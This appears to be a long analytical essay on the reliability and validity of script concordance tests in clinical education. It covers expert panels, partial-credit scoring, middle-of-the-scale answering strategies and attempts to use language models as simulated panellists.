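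A better way to tell whether the test measures a distinct skill or noise is to check whether the skill shows up in other results. *Evaluating clinical reasoning in first year DPT students* compared trainee physiotherapists' script concordance scores with their other results. The scores correlated at 0.024 with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of practical tasks at different stations, and at -0.052 with grade average. The OSCE and grade average correlated with each other at 0.484. The script concordance test had an alpha of 0.74, so poor internal consistency doesn't explain its near-zero correlations with the other two measures.

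This fits the noise interpretation better, but it isn't decisive, because practical exams and course grades may both miss whatever the script concordance test measures. Poor comparison tests are a real problem in this research. *The relationship between script concordance test scores in an obstetrics-gynecology rotation* (Monnier, Bedard and colleagues, 2011) reports a correlation of only 0.052 with an exam on the critical decisions in a case, but that exam's alpha, a measure of reliability, was 0.36. Still, anyone who believes the script concordance test measures a skill that the other tests miss needs independent evidence that the skill exists.

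### What people think when they answer

Researchers can also ask people to explain their answers. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 medical students write down their reasoning on each question before choosing a number. Wan then compared these explanations with the expert panel's reasoning.

| Credit earned | Answers | Reasoning matched the credit |
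|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 correct (99.6%) |
| Partial | 700 | 696 correct (99.4%) |
| None | 315 | 312 faulty (99.0%) |

On these figures, students almost never got credit for the wrong reasons or lost all credit despite having the right ones. But the figures are suspiciously good. The paper mentions only one coder and no attempt to hide the students' chosen numbers from that person. A coder who knows that an answer was right can easily find the explanation convincing. Wan and colleagues had also modified or discarded any question on which the panel split into two camps or scattered across the scale, so the study provides little evidence about questions on which experts seriously disagree.

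According to the coding, 696 answers received only partial credit even though the reasoning behind them was correct and agreed with the experts'. Perhaps the coding was too coarse to detect slightly weaker reasoning. Otherwise, these students lost marks for choosing +1 where most of the panel chose +2, or for holding a respectable minority view, and the difference between full and partial credit doesn't reflect a difference in the quality of reasoning.

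One question shows how sound reasoning can score zero. A man has had pain in his upper abdomen for three days, and the examinee learns that antacids relieve it. Most of the panel thought this made an endoscopy much less appropriate, because the procedure is invasive and he had no warning signs. Many students assumed that the pain was persistent or recurrent, answered that an endoscopy was now more appropriate, and scored zero. Wan and colleagues rewrote the case to make clear that he had never had the pain before. They say that a significant number of students made this assumption, which seems hard to reconcile with their count of only three answers in the whole study that were correctly reasoned but matched no panellist's answer.

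Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *How do cognitive processes influence script concordance test responses?*, interviewed ten surgical residents and five staff surgeons about their answers. Largely as the theory predicts, they drew on scripts from past cases when they had them and otherwise worked through the problem deliberately. But their answers also depended on how they understood particular terms, whether they wanted more information, whether they disagreed with the proposed management, and whether they wanted to seem confident or humble. *Assessing Decision-Making Skills in Surgery* (Gawad, 2018), the thesis behind this study, adds that people who choose different numbers may have the same rationale. That supports the more worrying explanation of the 696 partial-credit answers.

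### The experts' own reasoning

Students' explanations can show only whether they think like the panel. The scoring also assumes that each panellist, in choosing a number, considered a plausible proposal, judged how much the new fact strengthened or weakened the case for it, and would judge it much the same way again.

Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, checked this with ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had served as the panel for an existing test. Nine months later, they answered 15 of its cases again and explained their answers, giving 150 expert-case pairs. In 30 pairs, the expert would not ordinarily have considered the proposed action at all, and in 54, the expert would have collected more data first, so in those cases the experts were judging a decision they would not have been making.

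The experts were also inconsistent. The weighted kappa between their old and new answers was 0.33, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They still reported being confident in their answers. After reading one another's reasoning, they changed their preferred answer in 30 of the 150 instances. Some inconsistency is to be expected from thoughtful people facing hard cases, and some experts had good local reasons for their choices, such as what their own hospital could offer. But students should not lose marks on the basis of an answer key that would have been different nine months later.

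Experts can agree closely on a script concordance test and still disagree widely about what to do. Lineberry and colleagues looked at 133 instances in which groups of experts agreed about the effect of a new fact. In 118 of them (89%), the experts disagreed about how suitable the action had been beforehand. Suppose a test result makes two doctors more inclined to operate, so both answer +1. One was strongly against surgery and is now mildly against it, while the other was leaning towards surgery and is now sure. They give the same answer but would treat the patient differently. This doesn't invalidate the question, which asks only about the change.

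Lineberry and colleagues concluded that the experts' thinking did not fit the usual interpretation of the scores. They suggested using similar exercises to guide learning instead. Their study was small and covered one specialty in one country, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

In a published reply in the same journal, *Expert responses in script concordance tests*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019) welcomed this kind of detailed validation as a way to clarify uncertainties about the scores. In their 2020 think-aloud paper, they argued more specifically that Lineberry and colleagues had studied complex and controversial cases for qualified doctors, and that panels are less likely to vary on the simple cases that medical schools use. Wan accordingly claims support for the test in undergraduate education in a 2020 thesis that includes both papers, *Exploring the Validity of Script Concordance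 Testing to Assess the Clinical Reasoning of Medical Students*.

The reply defends the test by restricting it to cases on which experts mostly agree, where partial credit matters least. This is a fair defense of a medical school exam, since a school can write simpler questions and nothing in the Argentine study shows that its exam is worthless. But an examiner who wants to score contested items, about medicine or AI conduct, will be working under conditions closer to Lineberry and colleagues'.

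A newer study suggests that only a minority of experts' numbers fail to match their reasons. *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration* (Perdrix, 2026) reports on 16 physiotherapists who justified each of their answers to 21 cases. Of the 336 answers, 37 (11%) seemed inconsistent with the expert's justification. In 20 of these, the justification was just incomplete, which leaves 17 clear or probable mismatches, about 5%. One expert also gave several answers that fitted the stated justification but that two reviewers independently judged to be clinically wrong. An examiner who collected only numbers would have put all of these answers into the scoring key without noticing. Asking for written justifications is an easy way to catch such answers, although removing them did not make this panel any more homogeneous.

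These doubts have influenced what researchers recommend, although Wan and colleagues' medical school has included script concordance questions in exams that count since 2010. Gawad advises revising the format before using it in such exams, Steinberg and colleagues think it may be more useful for feedback than for high-stakes decisions, and *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* recommends against using it to grade students at that level. Using the test for feedback requires less evidence that its scores are valid, because a student who disagrees with a panellist's reasoning can still learn from it.

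### Do scores predict performance with patients?

*Measurement of clinical reflective capacity early in training* (Brailovsky, 2001), the best-known attempt to predict later performance from script concordance scores, followed only 24 students in Quebec. It compared their scores at the end of clinical rotations with their results at the end of family medicine residency two years later. The early scores correlated at about 0.45 with two assessments of clinical reasoning, one using short written answers and the other simulated consultations. The correlation with an OSCE was 0.34 and not statistically significant.

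A correlation of 0.45 over two years would be useful if it held up, since it means the early score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the later one. With only 24 people, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72. All the later measures were also exams, so someone who is good at exams, or simply knows a lot, would tend to do well both times.

Supervisors' ratings come closer to real work. Monnier and colleagues compared the test scores of 129 students in obstetrics and gynaecology with ratings of their clinical reasoning by the doctors who had supervised them on the wards. The correlation was 0.262, so the test accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. A strong correlation would have been hard to find because the supervisors gave almost everyone similar marks (mean 8.4 out of 10, standard deviation 0.4). However, the panel came from the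 same institution's teaching staff, and teachers may rate students more highly when the students think as they do, which could have raised the correlation.

Steinberg and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.12, between residents' scores and official ratings of their patient care, which is not significantly different from zero. They point out that raters often disagree when using this rating system, which may partly explain the weak result. The sample is also small enough that the true correlation could be similar to the one Monnier and colleagues found.

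Nobody appears to have compared script concordance scores with what happened to patients, such as missed diagnoses or avoidable complications. In 2005, Bland and colleagues called for research on whether the scores predict clinical performance, but the evidence still consists of a few weak or moderate correlations with exams and supervisors' opinions. A more convincing study would test a large group of doctors, audit their patients' records over the following years, and check whether script concordance scores predicted errors better than an exam of factual knowledge did.

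## How much does the score depend on who is on the panel?

An examiner builds the scoring key of a script concordance test from the answers of ten or twenty doctors, out of the thousands who are qualified. A different ten or twenty would have produced a somewhat different key.

Take the invented question about positional vertigo again, and suppose that its panel happened to mirror the whole profession. Then 20% of all qualified doctors would answer -2, 40% would answer -1, 30% would answer 0 and 10% would answer +1. In a random panel of n doctors, the share choosing the true modal answer, -1, has a standard error (the typical gap between a sample's result and the truth) of

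√(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

With ten panellists, that is about 15 percentage points, so it is ordinary for three, four or five of them to choose -1. The table also gives the chance that more panellists choose 0 than -1, in which case the profession's most common answer does not earn full credit.

| Panellists | Standard error of the modal share | Chance that 0 outpolls -1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 30% |
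| 10 | 15 points | 28% |
| 20 | 11 points | 25% |
| 50 | 7 points | 17% |

With ten panellists, the two answers also tie about 14% of the time, so -1 beats 0 outright in only 58% of panels. The result becomes more reliable only slowly as panels grow, and even with 200 doctors, 0 would come out ahead about 4% of the time.

Aggregate scoring reduces the effect of one panellist changing their answer. If one of the ten panellists switches from -1 to 0, the credit for -1 falls from 1 to 0.75 and the credit for 0 rises from 0.75 to 1. Under single-best-answer scoring, the same switch would take a student who answered -1 from full marks to zero. This is a decent argument for partial credit even for someone who doubts that minority answers have any merit, because a small panel often can't reliably show which answer most experts would choose.

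Averaging over many questions also reduces the panel's effect on the score. Suppose the choice of panel typically moves the credit for a student's answer by 0.25 on each question (an assumed figure). If these errors are independent, they move the average over 73 questions by only about 3 points out of 100. They aren't quite independent, because the same doctors answer every question and an unusually cautious panel will be cautious throughout. But much of the error is common to all the students. When a key gives too little credit for -1, everyone who chose -1 loses the same amount, so a change of panel can raise or lower a whole class's scores without changing the students' ranking much.

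### How many panellists are enough?

The usual advice on panel size comes from Gagnon and colleagues (2005), in *Assessment in the context of uncertainty*. They gave 73 questions to 80 residents, then drew many random panels of different sizes from a pool of 38 family doctors and rescored the residents against each panel. Panels of more than ten gave acceptable reliability and scores close to those from the full pool. They recommended 20 panellists for high-stakes exams and found little benefit from adding more.

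A panel of 30 drawn from a pool of 38 doctors will resemble the pool almost by construction, so the study shows how quickly panels come to match those 38 doctors, not the profession. It also covers only total scores. Twenty panellists may be enough to rank residents over 73 questions, but on the invented question they would still put the wrong answer ahead a quarter of the time. Finding out what experts think about one particular case requires a much larger panel.

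Some test developers use much smaller panels. In *ER-Reason* (2025), an AI benchmark with script concordance questions based on emergency room records, two attending physicians annotated each case and a third settled their disagreements. This produces one consensus score and discards the spread of opinion that the format is meant to capture.

Even well-chosen panellists change their answers when they retake the test. Duggan and Charlin (2016), in *Introducing recent medical graduates as members of Script Concordance Test expert reference panels*, had 63 panellists answer the same 50 questions twice, six months apart. Their table of responses shows that panellists repeated their earlier answer 59% of the time. In about 7% of cases they switched sides of the scale, for example from "slightly less useful" to "slightly more useful". Kappa for the two sets of answers was 0.46 overall and ranged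 from 0.25 to 0.75 for individuals. Lineberry and colleagues found a lower kappa of 0.33 among gastroenterologists, but theirs was weighted, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

These changes mostly cancelled out across the panel, whose average score was 77.2% the first time and 77.3% the second. The pass mark, which Duggan and Charlin's medical school sets four standard deviations below the panel's mean, is less stable. It would have been 49.3% the first time and 57.7% six months later if based only on the 17 general practitioners' answers. Their mean had risen by only 0.4 points, but their standard deviation had fallen from 7.1 to 5.1, and the rule multiplies that change by four.

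### Which doctors?

A bigger panel gives a more precise estimate of opinion in the group the examiner recruits from, but it doesn't show that this is the right group.

Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues (2007), in *Composition of the panel of reference for concordance tests*, scored 80 French residents in family medicine on 72 questions against two panels, one of 29 family physicians who taught and one of 29 who did not. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98 and ranked the residents very similarly. The residents averaged 72.0 against one panel and 76.3 against the other, and Charlin and colleagues concluded that they agreed more with their academic trainers than with doctors in the community.

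In a larger French study, *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* (Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues, 2020), 75 cardiologists and emergency physicians gave complete answers to 30 questions. The group included 31 residents, 21 physicians with up to about five years of experience after residency, and 23 with more. Of the 985 students who took the test, 935 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. The researchers drew panels of 20, 15 and 10 from each experience group and compared the students' median scores.

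| Panel drawn from | 20 panellists | 15 panellists | 10 panellists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 69.1 | 70.1 | 68.4 |
| Less experienced physicians | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| More experienced physicians | 65.4 | 66.0 | 62.5 |

The students scored lower as the panel's experience rose. Peyrony and colleagues call the differences weak, and for the median student they mostly are, but individual scores could change more. When the key came from experienced physicians instead of residents, scores fell by 3.7 points on average. The change for about 95% of students should lie between a loss of 11.5 points, enough to turn a comfortable pass into a fail, and a gain of 4.1.

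Two weaknesses in the study make the table hard to interpret in detail. The researchers drew only one random panel of each size from each group, so the low figure of 62.5 may come from an unusual set of ten doctors. Cronbach's alpha was also only 0.43 to 0.53, so the test ranked students unreliably whichever panel supplied the key.

The main counter-example on ranking is *Impact of reference panel composition on scores of script concordance test assessing basic nephrology knowledge* (Aniort, Trefond and colleagues, 2024), which scored 45 students on basic kidney medicine against two panels, one of nephrologists only and one that also included primary care physicians. The students averaged 65.6 against the nephrologists and 70.3 against the mixed panel. Changing the panel changed the rank of 71% of them, by 3.6 places on average.

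This probably doesn't contradict the French result of 0.98. The standard deviations that Aniort and colleagues report imply that their two sets of scores also correlated at about 0.98. In a class of 45, students with adjacent ranks are often less than a point apart, so a small change in scores can swap them. Both studies are compatible with the view that changing the panel shifts average scores by a few points, keeps strong students well above weak ones, and reorders students whose scores were close. An examiner who wants to find the weakest tenth of a class can accept this, but a student one place below the cut-off has grounds for complaint, because a different panel might have placed them above it.

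Rescaling can correct part of the shift in averages. *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* (Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2010) proposes the scale described earlier, which is based on the panel's own mean and standard deviation. When panelists disagree more with each other, their mean drops along with the students' scores. Rescaling allows for that drop, but it can't undo changes in how the students rank.

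The choice of panel may also determine whether a test appears to work. In *The Impact of Surgeon Experience on Script Concordance Test Scoring* (2021), Gawad and colleagues scored residents against a key made from 14 surgeons' answers. With this full-panel key, first-year residents averaged 69.1 and fifth-year residents 67.1, so four years of training seemed to make no difference. When the key included only answers from surgeons who had finished residency more than 25 years earlier, the averages were 52.0 and 63.3, and the difference was highly significant.

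This comparison is weak evidence that senior surgeons make better panellists, because it involved six first-year and five fifth-year residents and the researchers tried four different keys. If examiners choose the panel whose key makes scores rise with training, it would also be circular to cite that rise as evidence that the test is valid.

Petrucci, Nouh and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing clinical judgment using the Script Concordance test*, similarly conclude that examiners must use specialty-specific experts. They recruited 30 experts from six branches of general surgery and had each answer only the questions in their own field, so each question's scoring key came from five experts. Among 227 residents, alpha was 0.81 and average scores rose from 42.7 in the first year to 52.9 in the fifth. Asking experts about their own field is sensible, but the rise in scores with training doesn't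 prove that a general panel would have done worse, and five experts per question is very few.

When panellists differ in their values, the choice of group could affect the score more than any of these figures suggest. The most common answer to a question about prolonging treatment might differ between intensive care doctors and palliative care doctors, however many of each an examiner recruited. Recruiting more doctors would only measure each group's preference more precisely, and somebody would still have to decide whose preference to use in the scoring key.

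### Should examiners remove deviant answers?

A panel's answers usually include a few that are far from the rest. These may be careless errors, which don't belong in the scoring key, or the considered views of panelists who disagree with their colleagues.

Researchers have tried three ways of removing outliers from the answer key of a radiation oncology test: dropping panellists with very low total scores, dropping individual answers far from the mode, and asking experts to judge which answers to drop. With 45 panellists, none of them affected the reliability of the scores or the gaps between specialists, residents and students. With 15, reliability was still unaffected, but the gaps varied from one sample of panellists to another. Removing outliers therefore achieves little when the panel is reasonably large, because an answer chosen by only one of 45 panellists earns almost no credit anyway.

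Charlin and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of clinical reasoning in the context of uncertainty*, concluded that variation within the panel helps the test separate people with different levels of experience. If the whole panel agrees on an easy question, nearly every examinee gets it right, so the question does little to separate them. But a question can separate examinees well even if its key gives credit to some poor minority answers.

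Pruning also makes a panel look better than it is. On the invented vertigo question, the original ten panellists average 75%. If the examiner deletes the single +1 vote, which came from the panellist who disagreed most with the others, the remaining nine average 81%, although nobody's judgment has improved.

In the most detailed study of these choices, Perdrix and colleagues used their physiotherapists' written justifications to compare seven strategies for cleaning up the key. One used only a statistical method, the Rasch model, which estimates each expert's ability and each question's difficulty, then flags answers that are surprising given those estimates. Three others relied on reading the justifications and removing answers that didn't fit them, with increasingly strict criteria. The last three combined both methods.

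The model flagged 11 of the 336 answers, but eight of those had justifications that fitted the number chosen. It missed all six answers that most clearly contradicted the expert's own reasons. If a panellist ticks the wrong box and happens to land on a popular answer, no statistical check will detect the mistake. Deleting the 11 flagged answers also made the panel less homogeneous, widening the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring experts by more than half.

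Perdrix and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say it would have been wrong to exclude the eight flagged answers with consistent justifications. Four of the 11 flagged answers came from the expert, mentioned earlier, whose consistently argued answers two reviewers judged to be clinically wrong. At least four others were unusual and consistently argued, and no one found them to be wrong. The statistics helped the reviewers identify an expert whose answers needed a closer look, but they couldn't show whether those answers were wrong, or why.

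The danger of deleting answers by their distance from the mode is clearest when the majority is wrong. In Lubarsky and colleagues' made-up panel of 15, for example, nobody counted half-hour attacks as evidence against positional vertigo. If an ear specialist joined as a sixteenth panellist and answered -2, she would be the only one who was right, and her answer would be the first deleted.

Reading the justifications is much safer, but examiners tend to read them unevenly. In the physiotherapy study, the two reviewers checked the clinical content of only one deviant expert's answers, because a full review would have taken more resources. They would therefore have missed an error shared by most of the panel. A fairer procedure would have reviewers judge a mixed sample of common and uncommon answers, without knowing which were which, and remove only those whose stated reasons contain a definite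 mistake. On questions of values, reviewers will often find no such mistake, and then the answer should stay.

### What do experts score on their own test?

Experts don't get 100% on a test keyed to their own answers. Someone whose answers follow the same distribution as the panel's can expect a score of

(sum of the squared shares) / (largest share)

because each answer comes up as often as its share and earns its share divided by the largest one. For the invented question, this is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 0.4 = 0.75. Real panels do about as well. Deschênes and colleagues cite a review in which experts' averages on concordance tests were typically around 76.6%.

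The panel's average score doesn't measure how much the experts agree. A panel that splits evenly between -2 and +2 averages 100%, just as a unanimous panel does, so an examiner has to look at the votes to tell them apart.

Removing each expert's own vote before scoring that expert helps somewhat. If ten panellists split five against five, their average falls to 80%, because each now has four others who agree and five who disagree. A unanimous panel still averages 100%. The corrected average, which was 60% on the invented vertigo question, is also a fairer benchmark for a candidate, because it estimates how another doctor from the same profession who did not help write the key would score against a panel one member smaller.

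In the bilingual care test by Deschênes and colleagues, the correction lowered each of the 14 experts' scores by between 4.1 and 7.5 points. The corrected scores ranged from 52.2% to 85.3%, and the lowest was far below the next lowest, which was 65.6%.

That one person has a large effect on any pass mark tied to the panel's spread. Two standard deviations below the corrected mean of 76.2% is 58.3%, so the lowest-scoring expert would fail. If the examiner leaves out that expert's score and changes nothing else, the other 13 have a mean of 78.0% and a standard deviation of 5.9, the pass mark rises to about 66.3%, and the next-lowest expert fails as well. A candidate with 62% would pass if the examiner kept the outlier's score and fail if the examiner dropped it. That choice depends on whether the outlier was careless or had a different view of what patients are owed, which can't be determined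 from the scores.

### Can language models replace the panel?

Panels are hard to recruit. In the French study of experience, 33 of the 108 doctors who responded left their forms incomplete, and Duggan and Charlin brought in recent graduates partly to avoid exhausting their senior volunteers. A language model can answer a whole test in minutes, so educators have begun to try simulated panels.

For *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (2025), Hudon, Phan and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write 32 questions about heart and lung complaints. Six simulated experts supplied the scoring key: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, each used once with the course's lecture notes and guidelines in the prompt and once without. Twenty-five second-year students in Montreal then took the test and averaged 22.8 out of 32. The models' answers correlated with the students'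 at 0.64 on average when the prompt included the course material and at 0.41 when it did not. Hudon and colleagues conclude that models given such material can reliably simulate expert clinical reasoning.

The correlations don't support that conclusion. The students were in their second year, so a simulated expert that agreed with them perfectly would have answered like a second-year student. A simpler explanation for the higher figure is that the students had taken the course the lecture notes came from, so models given the notes answered more like them. Showing expertise would require comparing the models with experts, and Hudon and colleagues list the lack of a human panel among their limitations.

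One of their questions asks how a normal oxygen saturation of 97% affects the hypothesis of severe pneumonia needing hospital treatment. One would expect it to count against the hypothesis. The students averaged 0.15 of a mark, the lowest result on the test. Perhaps most students misjudged the finding or misread the scale, or perhaps the models did. A panel of lung specialists, which was missing here, could have settled the matter quickly.

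Six simulated experts are also worth fewer than six votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that 100 people had already answered. The models tended to depart from the human majority on the same questions, with an average correlation between their errors of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

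effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9, the result is 2.2, meaning the nine models together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. By a similar calculation, panels of human annotators carried as much as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. At the same correlation, six models would be equivalent to about two votes, and six simulated experts made from three products are probably equivalent to fewer.

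Judging sentences is not clinical reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since Kohli's tests. But other models have shown the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models judging AI responses amounted to about 3.5 independent judges, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Adding people to a human panel reduces its sampling error, but with an average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would provide no more than about 2.6 effective votes.

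Prompting models to play different experts may produce more varied answers, but the variation needs to resemble that among real experts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared six human security experts with models instructed to answer as those experts. The humans' answers differed widely. The models' answers also varied, even when the same model answered repeatedly, but they matched the humans' only weakly. A partial-credit key built from such answers would award credit in proportions that don't reflect the opinions of any group of experts.

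Abouzeid and Sallam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development*, advise against using AI as the primary source of scoring. They would keep human panels of about 15 to 20 people for high-stakes tests and allow AI-assisted panels for practice and teaching if educators check the answers. This seems about right for students, who can dispute a doubtful explanation in class. A simulated panel is harder to defend when the examinee is a language model, because the examinee would get credit for mistakes it shares with the models that wrote the key.

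## Can a test-taker score well without judging well?

On the invented question about positional vertigo, an examinee who answers 0 earns three quarters of a mark, whether she weighed the evidence or just prefers the middle of the scale. If 0 earned that much on most questions, she could get a respectable score by choosing it every time, without reading the test. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, found a published test on which this strategy would have outscored most of the people who answered properly. This was one of three objections that led them to conclude that they could not recommend aggregate scoring.

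### Three objections to the scoring

They argued, first, that aggregate scoring makes the answer key logically inconsistent. The key to the vertigo question, for example, gives half a mark for saying that the 30-minute episodes nearly rule out positional vertigo, and a quarter of a mark for saying that they make it more likely. The same fact can't do both, so the key gives credit for at least one wrong answer.

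Aggregate scoring gives the modal answer full credit however divided the panel is. A defender could reply that nobody knows which panellists are right, and that partial credit hedges between them. That seems fair when the question really is open, but a sensible hedge would give less credit when the panel is less sure.

The second objection concerns reliability. Lineberry and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that researchers had generally relied on Cronbach's alpha and ignored error from the choice of panel, individual panellists and the occasion of the test. Alpha is calculated from one set of answers marked against one key, so it can be high even if a different panel would have produced a different key or the examinees would have answered differently a month later. Lineberry and colleagues therefore called claims of acceptable reliability premature. Later retests, in which panellists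 often changed their answers, suggest that this concern was justified.

Their third objection is that answers at the ends of the scale earn less on average than answers near the middle. Scores then depend partly on response style, a person's habit of using certain parts of a rating scale whatever the question. Someone who readily says "almost certain" tends to score lower than someone equally knowledgeable who prefers "more likely".

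Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed Bland and colleagues' kidney disease test, changing every answer of -2 to -1 and every +2 to +1. The average score on the 40 questions rose from 49.5% to 69.2%, with no change in what the examinees knew. An examinee who answered 0 throughout would have scored 57.6%, eight points above the examinees' actual average. *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2018) reports these figures.

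### Why the middle of the scale pays

Three invented questions show the mechanism. The first is the vertigo question, and the other two have panels of ten that lean towards "more likely". Each cell gives the number of panellists who chose an answer, then the credit that answer earns.

| Question | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 (0.5) | 4 (1) | 3 (0.75) | 1 (0.25) | 0 (0) |
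| Second | 0 (0) | 1 (0.2) | 5 (1) | 4 (0.8) | 0 (0) |
| Third | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (0.4) | 5 (1) | 3 (0.6) |
| Average credit | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

An examinee who always answers 0 earns 2.15 marks out of 3, or 72%. Random guessing earns 43% on average. An examinee who sees which way the panel leans on every question but gives strong answers (-2, +2 and +2) earns 37%, less than the average for guessing. Another who sees the same directions but answers -1, +1 and +1 earns 93%.

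The panellists average 78% on these questions, so the fourth examinee outscores the typical expert, and the one who always answers 0 comes within about six points of that average. The third and fourth examinees agree about the direction of every fact, but their scores differ by 56 points. Some of that gap may be deserved, but part of it may come only from differences in how they read the labels.

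Middle answers score so well for two reasons. Test writers look for uncertain cases, in which one new fact seldom settles the question, so most modal answers are moderate. An answer of 0 is also never more than two steps from the mode, while an answer of -2 can be four steps away.

The second reason applies even if the examiner spreads the modal answers evenly over the five points. Suppose an answer one step from the mode always earns half a mark, an answer two steps away earns a tenth, and anything further earns nothing. Someone who always answers 0 then averages 44%, and someone who always answers -2 averages 32%.

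### The defenders' own simulations

Supporters of the test did not accept the verdict. Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) published *Scoring the Script Concordance Test: not a black and white issue* in the same journal. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage returned to the subject in April 2014 with a letter titled *Script concordance tests: strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence*. That standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the scores, which seems right when an exam can delay someone's career.

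Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, objected that the kidney test had only eight panellists, too few for a stable key. They took three published tests with panels of 16 to 42 and calculated what two kinds of hypothetical examinee would have scored. One kind answered 0 to everything, and the other guessed at random, which they simulated 100 times per test. The figures in brackets are standard deviations below the real examinees' mean.

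| Test | Real examinees' mean | Always 0 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 (0.7) | 35.8 (2.4) |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 (1.7) | 35.9 (3.6) |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 (2.2) | 42.6 (3.4) |

Guessing clearly produces low scores. (The abstract gives 2.1 as the smallest gap for guessers, but the figures in the body of the paper give 2.4.) Always answering 0 works much better. With a pass mark two standard deviations below the mean, an examinee who did this would pass two of the three tests. In radiation oncology, she would score 52.2, slightly above the average of 51.6 for medical students who took the test as intended. Lubarsky and colleagues, who include some of the method's main advocates, accept that this is a significant threat to the test's validity.

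The small size of the panel, which they complain about, explains less than one might expect. Answering 0 throughout earned 57.6% on the kidney test and between 51.7% and 53.2% on the other three. The real examinees' average scores varied much more, from 49.5% on the kidney test to between 59% and 68% on the others. So whether always answering 0 beats the average depends mostly on how well everyone else does.

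Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees use the trick. Students and residents chose 0 for just under a quarter of their answers, no more often than the panellists did. In *The script concordance test*, a commentary on the study, Custers (2018) thinks a partial version is more realistic. People who don't know an answer may favour 0 because it feels like the least risky choice, and a student could also do this deliberately.

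A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a student taking the radiation oncology test earns full marks on 40% of the questions and answers 0 on the rest. If answering 0 earns the same average score on those questions as on the whole test, her total is 40 + 0.6 × 52.2, or about 71%, which is what the residents averaged. If she guessed at random on the rest instead, she would score about 61%. Full marks on 40% of the questions is a generous assumption, but the ten-point gain from knowing when to answer 0 doesn't depend on it.

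The 2018 simulations also left out the strategy that raised scores more in the original reanalysis, which was to answer normally but avoid the ends of the scale. *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) had already examined it on two sets of questions about lung disease and intensive care. The panel had 16 attending physicians, and 26 trainees took the tests. Avoiding extreme answers would have raised the ten lowest scorers' results by at least one standard deviation on both sets, so a larger panel does not remove the problem.

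### Choosing different questions

If 0 is the modal answer too often, the obvious remedy is to use fewer questions with that modal answer. Lubarsky and colleagues tried this on the radiation oncology data, removing such questions one at a time from the original 22. The examinee who always answered 0 did not fall more than two standard deviations below the mean until six were left. They report this as 6.7%, which is the share of the original 90 questions, but six is about 8% of the 74 that remained. Alpha fell only from 0.904 to 0.868.

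Knowing that a fact is irrelevant is a clinical skill, and Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that the test loses much of its ability to assess it if these questions are removed. They also tried the remedy on only one dataset, so the threshold may differ for other tests.

Custers doubts that the remedy would last, because students would learn that 0 is rarely the best answer and start avoiding it. He adds that students who know some probability theory already have a reason to avoid it. Strictly speaking, very few facts leave the probability of a diagnosis unchanged, because a fact with no direct bearing on one diagnosis may make a rival more likely and so make the first less likely.

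See and colleagues instead proposed adding questions whose modal answers are at the ends of the scale. When these made up half of a hypothetical test, avoiding the extremes no longer helped. Moving half of the modal answers to the ends has a similar effect in the earlier example with invented credits. Someone who always answers -2 then averages 35%, and someone who always answers 0 averages 38%.

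Wan and colleagues put the idea into practice at their Australian medical school. In 2012, about a third of the modal answers in their exams were at the ends of the scale, and from 2013 the team aimed for half. A fourth-year student who answered 0 throughout in 2012 would have scored 51.3%, enough to pass. On the eight exam papers from 2013 to 2016, answering 0 throughout would have scored between 13.7% and 35%, a clear fail.

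Avoiding extreme answers also stopped raising scores. In 2012, it would have raised the average of the weakest tenth of third-year students from 50.2% to 55.6%, though it would have made no significant difference to the fourth-years. On every test paper after the change, it would have lowered the weakest students' average, by between 0.9 and 13.6 points.

Wan and colleagues count these losses as a success, and the losses do remove the incentive to play safe. But response style may still affect scores, now in the opposite direction. A student who understands the evidence but is reluctant to say "much more likely" could lose more than ten points on some papers. That penalty is fair only to the extent that the panel's choice between +1 and +2 reflects the evidence rather than the panellists' own habits.

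Balancing the ends of the scale against the middle doesn't ensure a balance between positive and negative answers. On the third-year paper of 2013, the modal answer was -2 for 15 of the 40 questions and +2 for five. Based on Wan and colleagues' figures for the average credit of each option, a student who answered -2 to every question would have scored about 47%, compared with an average of 49.5% for the weakest tenth of real students. An examiner using this remedy should calculate the score from giving each of the five answers throughout, and perhaps from a few mixed strategies, before the exam goes out.

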